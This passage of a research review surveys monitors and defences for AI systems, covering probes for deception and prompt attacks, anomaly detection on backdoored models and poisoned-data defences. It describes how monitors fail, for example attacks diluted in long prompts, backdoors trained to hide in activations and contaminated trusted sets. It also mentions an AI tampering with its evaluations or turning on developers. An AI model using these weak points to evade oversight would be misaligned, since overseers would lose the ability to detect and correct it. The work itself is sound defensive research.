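Kramár and colleagues found a gap in coverage that more data of the same kind would not have closed. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks. A 1,000-token attack makes up only about 0.1% of a million-token prompt, so it barely changes the average.

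An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each word piece, missed 88% of the long attacks when trained only on short prompts, but only 1.3% when the training data included long ones. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. A cheaper remedy was to use a probe that took the highest score among short stretches of text, which missed 3% of the long attacks without any long prompts in its training data.

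The source of the examples can matter too. Some are off-policy, meaning that the monitored model did not write them, such as lies that a developer composed on its behalf. Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of how developers generate training data varies greatly by behaviour, and is largest for behaviours that depend on the intent behind a reply instead of its surface form. Kirch and colleagues also concluded that closing the gap between domains may take much more diverse data. That fits the coverage test, in which instruction-following, the concept least visible on the surface, transferred worst.

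Deception may also come in several kinds, with examples of one kind representing the others poorly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes aimed at 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery. On synthetic examples of each type, the matching probe beat a general one in 12 of 16 cases. However, the matching probe was among the three best for its type in only eight cases, so these types may not correspond to how deception is represented in the activations.

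Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to cover deception with one collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. They tested their probes on AI agents that secretly pursued a second task alongside the one the user had set. AUROC was still rising when they trained on the full set of about 153,000 examples, and their best probe reached 0.987.

Differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that 80 examples can be nearly enough. Here, the agents' behaviour was less like the training data, and the strongest probe was a small neural network reading six layers, which can use more data than a linear probe can. The definition of "enough" also matters. Checkervarty treats a curve as saturated once no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 to the AUROC. Going from 590 examples to 153,000 takes eight doublings, so a curve that looked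 saturated at 590 could still gain almost 0.08.

### A ranking without a threshold

Checkervarty reports only AUROC, and Tyagi and Heimersheim describe no separate calibration set for their 1% false-alarm rate. Both sets of results show how well a probe could do if its threshold were already set correctly. A company would have to set that threshold using harmless examples the probe had not trained on, and would need at least 299 of them to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1%.

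A company with thousands of harmless examples can keep most of them out of training. In the simple model above, three harmful and 1,750 harmless examples gave a variance of about 0.33σ². Setting aside 1,000 of the harmless examples for calibration would raise the variance by only about 0.2%. Kramár and colleagues likewise used far more ordinary prompts to choose thresholds (8,283) and to test them (33,132) than to train probes.

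A large calibration set still gives a poor threshold if its prompts are unlike the ones the probe will monitor. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds without any long prompts. One of their probes, which used the highest scores anywhere in a prompt, flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of long ones. A longer prompt has more places where a high score can occur, even if nothing in the prompt is harmful.

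The same problem affects probes that learn from very few examples. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a detector for violations of written rules from ten pairs of compliant and violating texts, using further labelled examples to choose the layer and the threshold. It reached an AUROC of 0.952 on the kind of data it had learned from. When they pooled several datasets and tested on one they had left out, the average fell to 0.728, the same as a simple word-counting model's. The threshold transferred even less well. When they used a single threshold across domains, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection rose to between 77% and 94%. The detector's verdicts also hardly depended on the rule, since deleting it from the text left accuracy unchanged.

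*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a similar failure in five probes. Their AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad mixture of harmful and harmless requests, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a harmless counterpart. At the old thresholds, each probe flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing new thresholds from matched pairs still left substantial errors, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlapped.

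The shortage of harmful examples also makes a probe's miss rate hard to estimate. If a company tests its probe on ten new, independent attacks and the probe catches them all, the company can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 26%. With three attacks, the limit is 63%.

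## Experiments on detectors that learn only from trusted examples

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines a model's internal processing. It aims to flag outputs that the model produces for unusual reasons, even when the outputs themselves look normal. In a list of research ideas on the forum LessWrong, Erik Jenner defines the task by a model, a set of trusted inputs and a set of untrusted inputs. He assumes that the model's behaviour on the trusted inputs is normal. The detector has to sort the untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous without any training labels for them.

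Jenner worries that an AI might tamper with the measurements its developers use to judge it, so that its work looks better than it is, or that it might behave well throughout training and turn against its developers once it could succeed. Developers may have no examples of either, but they have many cases in which they believe the model behaved well for ordinary reasons.

Jenner notes that researchers have no accepted formal definition of an "anomalous mechanism". In practice, each detector measures how far a case is from the trusted set, so harmless but unfamiliar cases can also trigger it.

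### Measuring distance from the trusted set

A common choice of score is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer records the activations at one layer for every trusted example, then computes their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. A new case with activations a gets the score

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. For several numbers, it also accounts for their correlations. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The values 2 and 2 fit this correlation and score about 2.1. The values 2 and −2 are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but they go against the correlation and score about 8.9.

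A small trusted set gives a poor estimate of the covariance matrix Σ. For a layer with 4,096 activations, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer than 4,097 examples, the estimate has no inverse because the examples don't vary in some directions. Developers can address this by blending the estimate with a simpler matrix, as Keenan and colleagues did for the Mahalanobis detectors in their comparisons.

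The Mahalanobis distance suits a trusted set that forms a single cloud. If the set forms several clusters, a case in the empty space between them may get a low score. The local outlier factor compares densities instead:

LOF(a) = average density around the trusted examples nearest to a / density around a

Density here is roughly one divided by the average distance to the nearest trusted examples. A score near 1 means the new case is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs, and a much higher score means it is isolated. If the assistant's trusted set contained only a few widely spaced toxicology questions, a new toxicology question could be some distance from them without getting a high score.

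Attribution features measure how activations affect the answer. For a yes-or-no question, let F be the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and let h be the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between words. Replacing h with its average, h̄, would change F by approximately

(h̄ − h) · ∂F/∂h

The developer repeats this estimate for every head and scores the resulting list of effects with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor.

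A developer who doesn't need immediate scores can collect a batch of untrusted cases before scoring any of them. One batch method, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. If the untrusted batch then varies much more in one direction, an anomaly may be the cause, so the score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along that direction. The method needs no labels, but it works best when the batch contains many anomalies of the same kind, and it cannot stop the first attack as it happens.

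### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested these scores in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt named a character such as Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named one such as Bob. On addition problems, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detectors learned from Alice's prompts and had to flag Bob's.

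In an earlier version with two names, a detector could succeed by flagging every prompt without the word "Alice". EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, had reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version. The new version has 16 names of each kind. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions and four of Alice's names. The test used the hardest quarter and twelve names of each kind absent from the trusted set. Even the harmless test prompts differed from the trusted ones in name, content and difficulty, so a detector that responded only to unfamiliarity would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

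The table shows results for detectors that score one case at a time. On three tasks, Llama did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently in the test questions, so there was no difference for the detectors to find.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
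| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.95 | not learned | not learned |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | not learned | not learned |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | not learned | not learned |

By accident, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. This made Alice's test prompts unusual in the same way as Bob's, which probably explains some of the poor result. But the population questions had a similar imbalance, and detectors still did well on them with Mistral.

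No detector worked well on every task. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implied another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.51 on activations and 0.96 on attribution features. On sentiment, activations did better, with 0.66 against 0.43 for attribution features. A developer without labelled anomalies would not know which to choose, so the "best detector" columns overstate the performance that developer could expect. Simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the results. Adding more scores based on activations would probably help little, because the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor succeeded and failed in nearly the same places, with a correlation of 0.97.

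Scoring whole batches helped on Mistral, where quantum entropy averaged 0.94, against 0.85 for the best single-case detector. On Llama the gain was smaller, from 0.76 to 0.79. EleutherAI points out that Bob always uses the same faulty method, which favours batch scoring, and that the advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new type.

A harmless change, such as harder questions, could also mislead the batch method. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on the population questions, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob's prompts from Alice's, and the second direction separated the trusted prompts from Alice's harder ones. If the change in difficulty had caused the greater variation, quantum entropy might have flagged difficult questions instead of wrong methods.

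### A separation the trusted set cannot reveal

In a second update, EleutherAI looked for the reason why detection was so much worse on Llama. Llama followed Bob's rules less confidently than Mistral did, but this did not fully explain the gap. A better explanation was how far apart the two kinds of prompt lay in the activations at each layer. The researchers measured this as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

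where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for each kind of prompt and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test prompts together. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower values than Mistral.

A developer who has only trusted examples cannot compute S, because it requires examples of Bob's behaviour. EleutherAI looked at a substitute that does not require them, the variance of the model's output scores, but it explained only about 21% of the variation in S. More trusted examples would give a better estimate of normal activations, but they would not increase the distance between Bob's prompts and Alice's.

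More elaborate representations didn't solve the problem either. EleutherAI tried a normalising flow, which transforms the activations into a simpler distribution, and a sparse autoencoder, which describes them with a few active features from a large dictionary. With each, the best anomaly score worked about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. The group concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

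### Asking whether trusted examples explain an output

Keenan and colleagues avoid activations altogether, partly because an attacker can train a backdoored model to keep its activations looking normal. They use influence functions, which estimate how training on one example would affect a model's error on another. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the model's own answer to the new case and to each trusted example, and treat these answers as correct. The method then measures what the model actually does and needs no true answer for the new case.
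2. Starting from the trained parameters, take many small random steps. A separate set of clean examples, the sampling set, steers the steps towards parameters that still work on normal data, and another term pulls them back towards the start.
3. After each step, measure the error on the new case and on every trusted example. A thousand steps give each of them a trace of 1,000 numbers.
4. Correlate the new case's trace with each trusted trace and average the results. A low average suggests that the new case relies on a different mechanism.

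For image classifiers, averaging within each class and keeping the highest average often worked better, because a normal picture of an aeroplane only has to behave like other pictures of aeroplanes.

The covariance between two traces is approximately

Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)) ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the error on example z, which measures how that error responds to each parameter. H measures how sharply the error on trusted examples curves in each direction. β controls how strongly the steps depend on that error, and γ sets the strength of the pull towards the starting point. A backdoor that doesn't affect normal performance should lie mostly in directions where the error on trusted examples barely curves, while clean examples depend on directions where it curves sharply. If the two gradients share no directions, the covariance is zero.

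In practice they overlap. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network of about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute H in full. Capturing 90% of the squared gradient took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for images with the trigger.

They then tested the method on versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with three kinds of backdoor. The simple backdoor responded to a fixed tag. The contextual one responded when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. For the third, the researchers trained the model to hide the trigger's effect on its activations.

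| Backdoor | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, best of four activation-based detectors | AUROC, functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Contextual trigger | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Hidden in activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

All the detectors had the same clean data, so the differences in their results came from the choice of score. On image classifiers, the researchers rated defences on a scale that combines attacks stopped with accuracy lost, where 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 is perfect. Their best single-case version averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. But they chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, so the result does not show how the method would perform with a threshold set in advance.

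The method can work with few trusted examples. On one image classifier with one type of backdoor, the class-based version had an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images, and using more than 250 brought only small gains. But the sampling set contained another 2,500 clean images, a number the experiment did not vary. The language-model tests used 313 trusted prompts and 4,096 sampling prompts. A developer would therefore need thousands of clean examples to reproduce either set-up, even though the method compares each new case with only a small part of them.

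The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Checking a million requests a day would require about 139 high-end processors running continuously. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening requests with a fast activation-based monitor first and using their method only on the suspicious ones.

### New or harmful?

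An experiment can show whether a detector responds to harm or just to novelty only if some of its harmless test cases also differ from the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues included such cases by testing on harder questions and new names. In Keenan and colleagues' main backdoor tests, the harmless test cases came from the same sources as the trusted ones, so those tests can't separate the two explanations. Keenan and colleagues also got perfect results on quirky addition with a batch version of the method, but their trusted and test questions were of the same difficulty.

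Their other experiments suggest that functional attribution also responds to novelty. When they gave a backdoored classifier photographs of house numbers, which its training data did not include, the photographs formed clusters far from both the clean and the triggered images. On a benchmark for recognising unfamiliar images, a single-case version had an AUROC of 0.865 when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones and 0.904 when they were very different. Those are good results for a novelty detector, but if a safety monitor flagged harmless unfamiliar images, each would be a false alarm.

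Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of harmless novelty directly in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models. One detector groups the examples into clusters using sparse-autoencoder features, keeps only the most often active features, and scores a new case by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. When the harmless test examples came from the same sources as the trusted ones, this detector's AUROC was 0.86 to 0.94 on the five larger models. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 26% to 68% of unsafe cases, while a linear probe trained with unsafe examples caught 91% to 96%.

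The researchers then added two kinds of harmless text that the trusted set lacked, sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. Across the six models, the AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On four of them it was about 0.52 or lower, which is close to chance or worse. The researchers then adjusted the scores within each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, which raised the AUROC to between 0.96 and 0.99. This adjustment needs little data, but it requires harmful examples, so the detector no longer learns from trusted examples alone.

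A larger trusted set of the old kind would not have fixed this. Chen and colleagues prove that, with K equal-sized clusters and at most s varying features in each, the error from having only n trusted examples shrinks roughly in proportion to √(Ks/n), so four times as many examples would halve it. But this error is relative to a detector fitted to unlimited safe data. Even that detector may fail to separate safe from unsafe inputs, depending on what the unsafe inputs are like, as the impossibility theorems for unfamiliar inputs suggest.

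Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested novelty and harm separately. They trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on a deliberately narrow dataset. They tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from that dataset, and on 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. They also combined the guard model with two novelty scores, Mahalanobis distance and perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text), both fitted only to safe conversations. All thresholds allowed 1% false alarms on familiar harmless conversations.

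| Monitor | New misbehaviour caught, average | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Same, with 20 Swahili conversations added to the trusted set | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance raised detection by six percentage points but flagged almost every Swahili conversation. If 1% of the invented assistant's harmless requests arrived in a language missing from the monitor's trusted set, such a monitor would raise nearly 10,000 extra false alarms a day, roughly doubling the total. The same monitor caught only 2.7% of conversations in which an assistant lied about missing tools or failed tool calls, and 1.8% of those in which it wrote insecure code. A harmless change of language apparently moved the activations much further than these kinds of misbehaviour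 did.

Twenty examples can have such a large effect because they change Σ. Suppose a share p of the trusted set is in Swahili, and Swahili shifts the activations by a fixed amount in one direction. These examples increase the trusted set's variance in that direction, so the shift can add at most (1 − p)/p to the squared distance, however large the shift is. With 20 Swahili conversations in a set of 40,000, the limit is about 2,000. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so the shift need not push a conversation outside the normal range. For the same reason, 20 similar attacks that slipped into the trusted set could hide later attacks of that kind.

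The choice of representation may also matter. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, also learn only from acceptable prompts and treat any large deviation as a possible threat. But they measure deviation in a space that represents the meaning of a text, and they report that a detector trained on safe English text works in more than 14 languages without retraining. In such a space, a translation may lie close to its original. But a harmless question on a new subject would still have a new meaning, so the detector could avoid false alarms caused by an unfamiliar language and still raise them for unfamiliar subjects.

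*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training a reference model on benign prompts until it reproduces the suspect model's activations, then scoring each new prompt by how much the two models' activations still differ. Because the reference is a full language model, it might also match the suspect model on new kinds of harmless prompts, so that the difference is large only when hidden behaviour is active. For the Swahili conversations, this would work only if the activations also matched in a language absent from the benign prompts.

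A detector can also require a second sign of trouble before it raises an alarm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests this for models that make predictions from tables of data. A change in the data counts as harmful if it makes predictions worse, and the detector judges the change as a whole instead of single cases. With a test for change alone, the detector correctly stayed silent on 50% of harmless changes. Also requiring the model's confidence to drop raised this to 83%, while detection of harmful changes fell only from 80% to 77%. On one set of bank-marketing records, the second requirement made no difference because the model's confidence collapsed even though the change was harmless. The detector still stayed silent only 23% of the time.

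## Experiments on backdoor defences and model repair

A detector has to catch a backdoor every time someone uses it. That is unnecessary if a developer can remove the backdoor from the model or keep tampered examples out of its training data. Researchers have tried both, mostly on image classifiers. They usually report attack success, which is the share of images with the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class, and clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary images it classifies correctly.

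### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, give the example of a model that identifies any face as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. Their method is one of those that search for the trigger on clean images and then train the model until it stops working. For a class t, the search looks for a mask m, which sets how strongly to cover each pixel, and a pattern Δ that together minimise

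average over clean images x of ℓ(f((1 − m) × x + m × Δ), t) + λ × (size of m)

Here f is the model, ℓ measures how far its answer is from class t, and λ sets the penalty for covering a large area. The defender repeats the search for every class. Making a model classify any picture as Bill Gates normally takes a large change, so a class is suspicious if a tiny patch is enough to produce it.

*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like. Its method, I-BAU, solves

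min over θ, max over δ, of the average of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over clean images x with labels y

The inner step finds the small change δ that most damages the model's answers when added to every clean image. The outer step adjusts the parameters θ so that the model answers correctly despite δ. Because the worst δ depends on θ, I-BAU uses an "implicit hypergradient" to account for that dependence when updating θ. In the paper's tests, I-BAU was the only defence that worked across all eleven attacks, and it remained effective with 100 clean images.

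I-BAU did less well in a later test by Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), reported in *Trap and Replace*. They gave it 2,500 clean images, 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Attack success averaged 9.8% over ten attacks but was 24.8% for one of them, and average clean accuracy fell from about 89% to 80%. They also had to retune the method, because its original settings suited a smaller network. So 2,500 images may not be quite enough for one network even if 100 are enough for another.

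### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, here meaning further training on clean, correctly labelled examples. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 2,000 clean images against five backdoors on CIFAR-10. Attack success averaged 88.4% before the repair and 92.6% after.

Training mainly changes a model where it makes mistakes. A backdoored model already classifies most clean images correctly, and those images don't contain the trigger, so training on them hardly affects the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. Adding more clean images of the same kind would probably not help. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU avoid this problem by making trigger-like images from clean ones.

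*Trap and Replace* uses a different method, which requires access to the poisoned training data. While the network learns to classify images, it also learns to reconstruct each one from the output of its earlier layers. Reconstruction keeps those layers focused on real visual detail, and the backdoor ends up mainly in the last few layers. The defender then replaces the last layers with new ones trained on clean images. The researchers varied the number of clean images for one attack, a faint pattern that succeeded 100% of the time against an undefended model with 89.3% clean accuracy.

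| Clean images | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.77% | 72.0% |
| 500 | 0.56% | 77.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.41% | 83.3% |
| 2,500 | 0.74% | 84.0% |

Using ten times as many clean images raised accuracy by 12 points but made no real difference to attack success. Discarding the infected layers removes the backdoor, and the clean images only train the new layers on the ordinary task. When the researchers left out the reconstruction task, the backdoor spread through the whole network, and replacing the last layers left attack success at 99.99%.

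Defences that search for tampered training examples depend on the size of the trusted set in a different way, because they have to learn from it what clean data look like. Han and colleagues report that the accuracy of one such method, De-Pois, falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share of the training data shrinks from 20% towards 0.5% (250 images on CIFAR-10).

### A few hundred benign examples

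Fine-tuning has worked much better on a different problem in language models. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after it was fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with other training data and methods. They traced it to several features in the model's activations, mainly one they call a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning the misaligned model on just a few hundred benign samples restored its alignment.

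The results probably differ from those of the image experiments because an emergently misaligned model misbehaves on ordinary prompts, so benign examples train directly against the behaviour. If one feature drives most of the misbehaviour, examples on almost any subject could also help suppress it. A language model that misbehaved only after a secret phrase would be more like the backdoored classifiers, and training it on benign conversations without the phrase might change little.

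The developer can also check a repair of emergent misalignment by asking the model ordinary questions. A model with a hidden trigger would pass that check both before and after the repair, so a few hundred examples is not a safe estimate of what it takes to remove a backdoor.

### Learning which labels to trust

A small clean set can also help while a model is still in training. *Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) introduced MW-Net, which handles training data with many wrong labels by deciding how much each example should count. A small weighting network V, with parameters Θ, takes the classifier's loss on a training example and returns a weight. With w for the classifier's parameters, the method solves two nested problems:

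w*(Θ) = the w that minimises the sum of V(ℓᵢ(w); Θ) × ℓᵢ(w) over the training examples

Θ* = the Θ that minimises the average loss of w*(Θ) on the clean examples

The method looks for weights on the training examples that produce a classifier with a low loss on the clean examples. If most training examples with a high loss have wrong labels, the weighting network learns to give them little weight.

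According to *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?* (2021), the small set doesn't have to be clean. The choice of loss function for that set is important here. Suppose there are K classes and a share η of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. If the loss is the mean absolute error, its expected value is

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × (the loss with correct labels) + a constant

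With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, the factor is 0.78. On average, the weighting network gets the same guidance as from a clean set, only weaker. This works because random errors cancel out. If someone had relabelled cats as dogs and changed nothing else, the errors would all point the same way and the formula would not hold.

### Five defences with bad examples in the trusted set

Zeng and colleagues ran the first focused study of what happens when tampered examples get into the trusted set. They tested five defences that rely on such a set, each with a clean set and with a contaminated one. The tampered images in the first four rows carry a standard backdoor trigger, and the bad examples in the last row have wrong labels.

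| Defence | Purpose | Bad examples | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find tampered images | 1 in 100 | Tampered images found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD | Recognise models with backdoors | 10 in 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 in 1,000 | Attack success (lower is better) | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
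| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 in 1,000 | Attack success (lower is better) | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 in 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

The frequency detector did far worse than guessing. The one tampered image in its clean set had probably taught it to treat the trigger as a sign of a clean image. MNTD uses its trusted set to train 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones, then learns to tell them apart. If the set contains tampered images, the supposedly clean models may learn the backdoor too.

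Neural Cleanse and I-BAU paste a trigger onto some of the trusted images and train the model to give the correct label anyway. A tampered image does the opposite by pairing the real trigger with the attacker's label. Zeng and colleagues explain that I-BAU pastes its trigger onto fewer images than Neural Cleanse, so a few tampered images can outweigh them. MW-Net was the least sensitive, probably because random wrong labels partly cancel out, whereas tampered images all train the model to link the trigger to the attacker's label.

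MW-Net still lost nine points of accuracy. This result and the claim that MW-Net can do without a clean set can both be right, because the claim depends on changing the method's loss function, and Zeng and colleagues tested the original version. Even with 20% of the labels wrong, MW-Net was 12 points more accurate than training with no defence.

According to the paper's summary, the defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% contamination, and Han and colleagues repeat this claim for all five. But in the table, contamination is below 1% only for I-BAU. It is exactly 1% for two other defences, 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for MW-Net. The table also has only one contaminated result for each defence, so the figures don't show how gradually performance declines.

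### Forty-eight inspectors

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether people could pick out a clean set by eye. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tampered with 100 images in each, using a different attack for each dataset. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies, assigned three to each dataset, and asked them to judge whether each image was clean and matched its label.

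The inspectors caught about 92% of images that had only a wrong label, and about 89% of those with both a trigger and a wrong label. They missed more than 86% of images that the attack had altered slightly but left correctly labelled. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

If a defender kept only the images that an inspector approved, attacks with a trigger and a wrong label would leave about 11 of the 100 tampered images among roughly 820 clean ones. That contamination of 1.3% is above the 0.8% that was enough to undo most of I-BAU's effect. For attacks that leave the label unchanged, contamination would fall only from 10% to about 9.5%.

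Auditing a source of images would be just as hard. To be 95% sure that less than 0.8% of the images are tampered, a perfect inspector would have to check 373 random images and find nothing wrong. An inspector who misses 86% of tampered images would have to check about 2,700, which is more images than most of these defences use. However, Zeng and colleagues note that people may do better with larger images than those in CIFAR-10, which are only 32 pixels wide.

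Automated tools were no more reliable. The researchers used five outlier-detection methods to each choose the 1,000 most normal-looking images from a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. Results varied widely from attack to attack, and many were worse than a random choice. In the most extreme case, all the images one tool chose from the attacked class had been tampered with. That tool reconstructs a typical member of each class from the trained model and selects images close to it. The model had probably learned the trigger as part of what was typical of the class.

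### Splitting a poisoned dataset

META-SIFT, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, relies on a difference between clean and tampered data. A model trained only on clean images should do badly on tampered ones, because it has never learned to connect the trigger with the attacker's label. The ideal version would therefore look for the subset B that maximises

the total loss, on everything outside B, of a model trained on B

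Trying every possible subset would take far too long. META-SIFT instead gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a classifier briefly on all the data.
2. Train a small network, much like the one in MW-Net, that turns each image's loss into a weight. The goal is for the classifier to learn from the images with high weights and have a high loss on the others.
3. Repeat the training several times with different random seeds.
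4. Crop, rotate, flip and blur the images at random, weight them with each trained pair of networks, and average the results.
5. Keep the images with the highest weights in each class.

The resulting sets of about 1,000 images contained no tampered images across four image collections and up to twelve attacks. I-BAU reduced attack success to 10.65% when it used such a set, but left it at 96.55%, almost as high as with no defence, when it used a random sample of the poisoned training data.

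META-SIFT needs tampered images to be a minority within each class. If half are tampered, it cannot reliably tell which half is clean, because a model trained on the tampered half would also do badly on the clean half. When 40% of the images in the affected classes were tampered, it still selected only clean images. At 50%, between 12% and 32% of the images it selected from those classes were tampered. An attacker is unlikely to control half of a huge web collection, but could more easily supply half of a rare class.

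For META-SIFT to work, tampered images must also differ enough from clean ones to cause a high loss. Zeng and colleagues tested this by adding noise that gave tampered images a low loss on a clean model, and META-SIFT still chose only clean images. However, the noise also ruined two of the three attacks, cutting the success rate of one from 100% to about 6%. The test therefore shows little about a well-disguised attack that still works.

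META-SIFT can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for most repairs. The images it selects worked slightly better than random clean images, possibly because they are especially clear examples of their class. If so, they would be poor for calibrating a monitor, because the threshold depends on unusual harmless cases, which META-SIFT tends to leave out.

### A trusted model instead of trusted data

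A defender can also use a trusted model to separate clean data from poisoned data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model that learned to match pictures with text and can classify images without further training. The method computes −log p(label) for each training image under both CLIP and the suspect model. A high score from CLIP suggests that the label is wrong. A low score from the suspect model after five rounds of training suggests that it has found a shortcut such as a trigger. Images outside the most suspicious 20% on both scores form the clean subset.

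Xu and colleagues then tested four existing repair methods with either this subset or a guaranteed clean set of 2,500 images. The methods were I-BAU, two that remove suspicious neurons, and mode connectivity repair, which moves the model's parameters towards a clean version. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 for fixed triggers and for triggers that vary from image to image.

| Repair method | Fixed trigger, clean set | Fixed trigger, separated set | Varying trigger, clean set | Varying trigger, separated set |
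|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 21.7% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 25.2% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 51.1% | 1.4% | 47.9% | 24.3% |
| I-BAU | 16.5% | 25.7% | 30.3% | 6.2% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 21.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The separated set did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its size, about 70% of the training data, or around 35,000 images. Because the two sets differ in both size and purity, the comparison doesn't show how much contamination a larger set can make up for. The exception was I-BAU with fixed triggers, which fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that I-BAU is especially sensitive to impurity, though it is only one result.

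The full CLIP-guided defence also trains the model to unlearn the most suspicious images, and attack success then averages 0.2% over eleven attacks. The defence depends on CLIP being able to classify the images with some accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, CLIP was right only 13.4% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits, and one attack still succeeded 100% of the time. CLIP itself could also have a backdoor. The defence still worked when the researchers gave CLIP a backdoor with the same trigger and target as the suspect model's, because the suspect model's low loss exposed the trigger. They tested this only with a simple patch, which is easy to detect from low loss.

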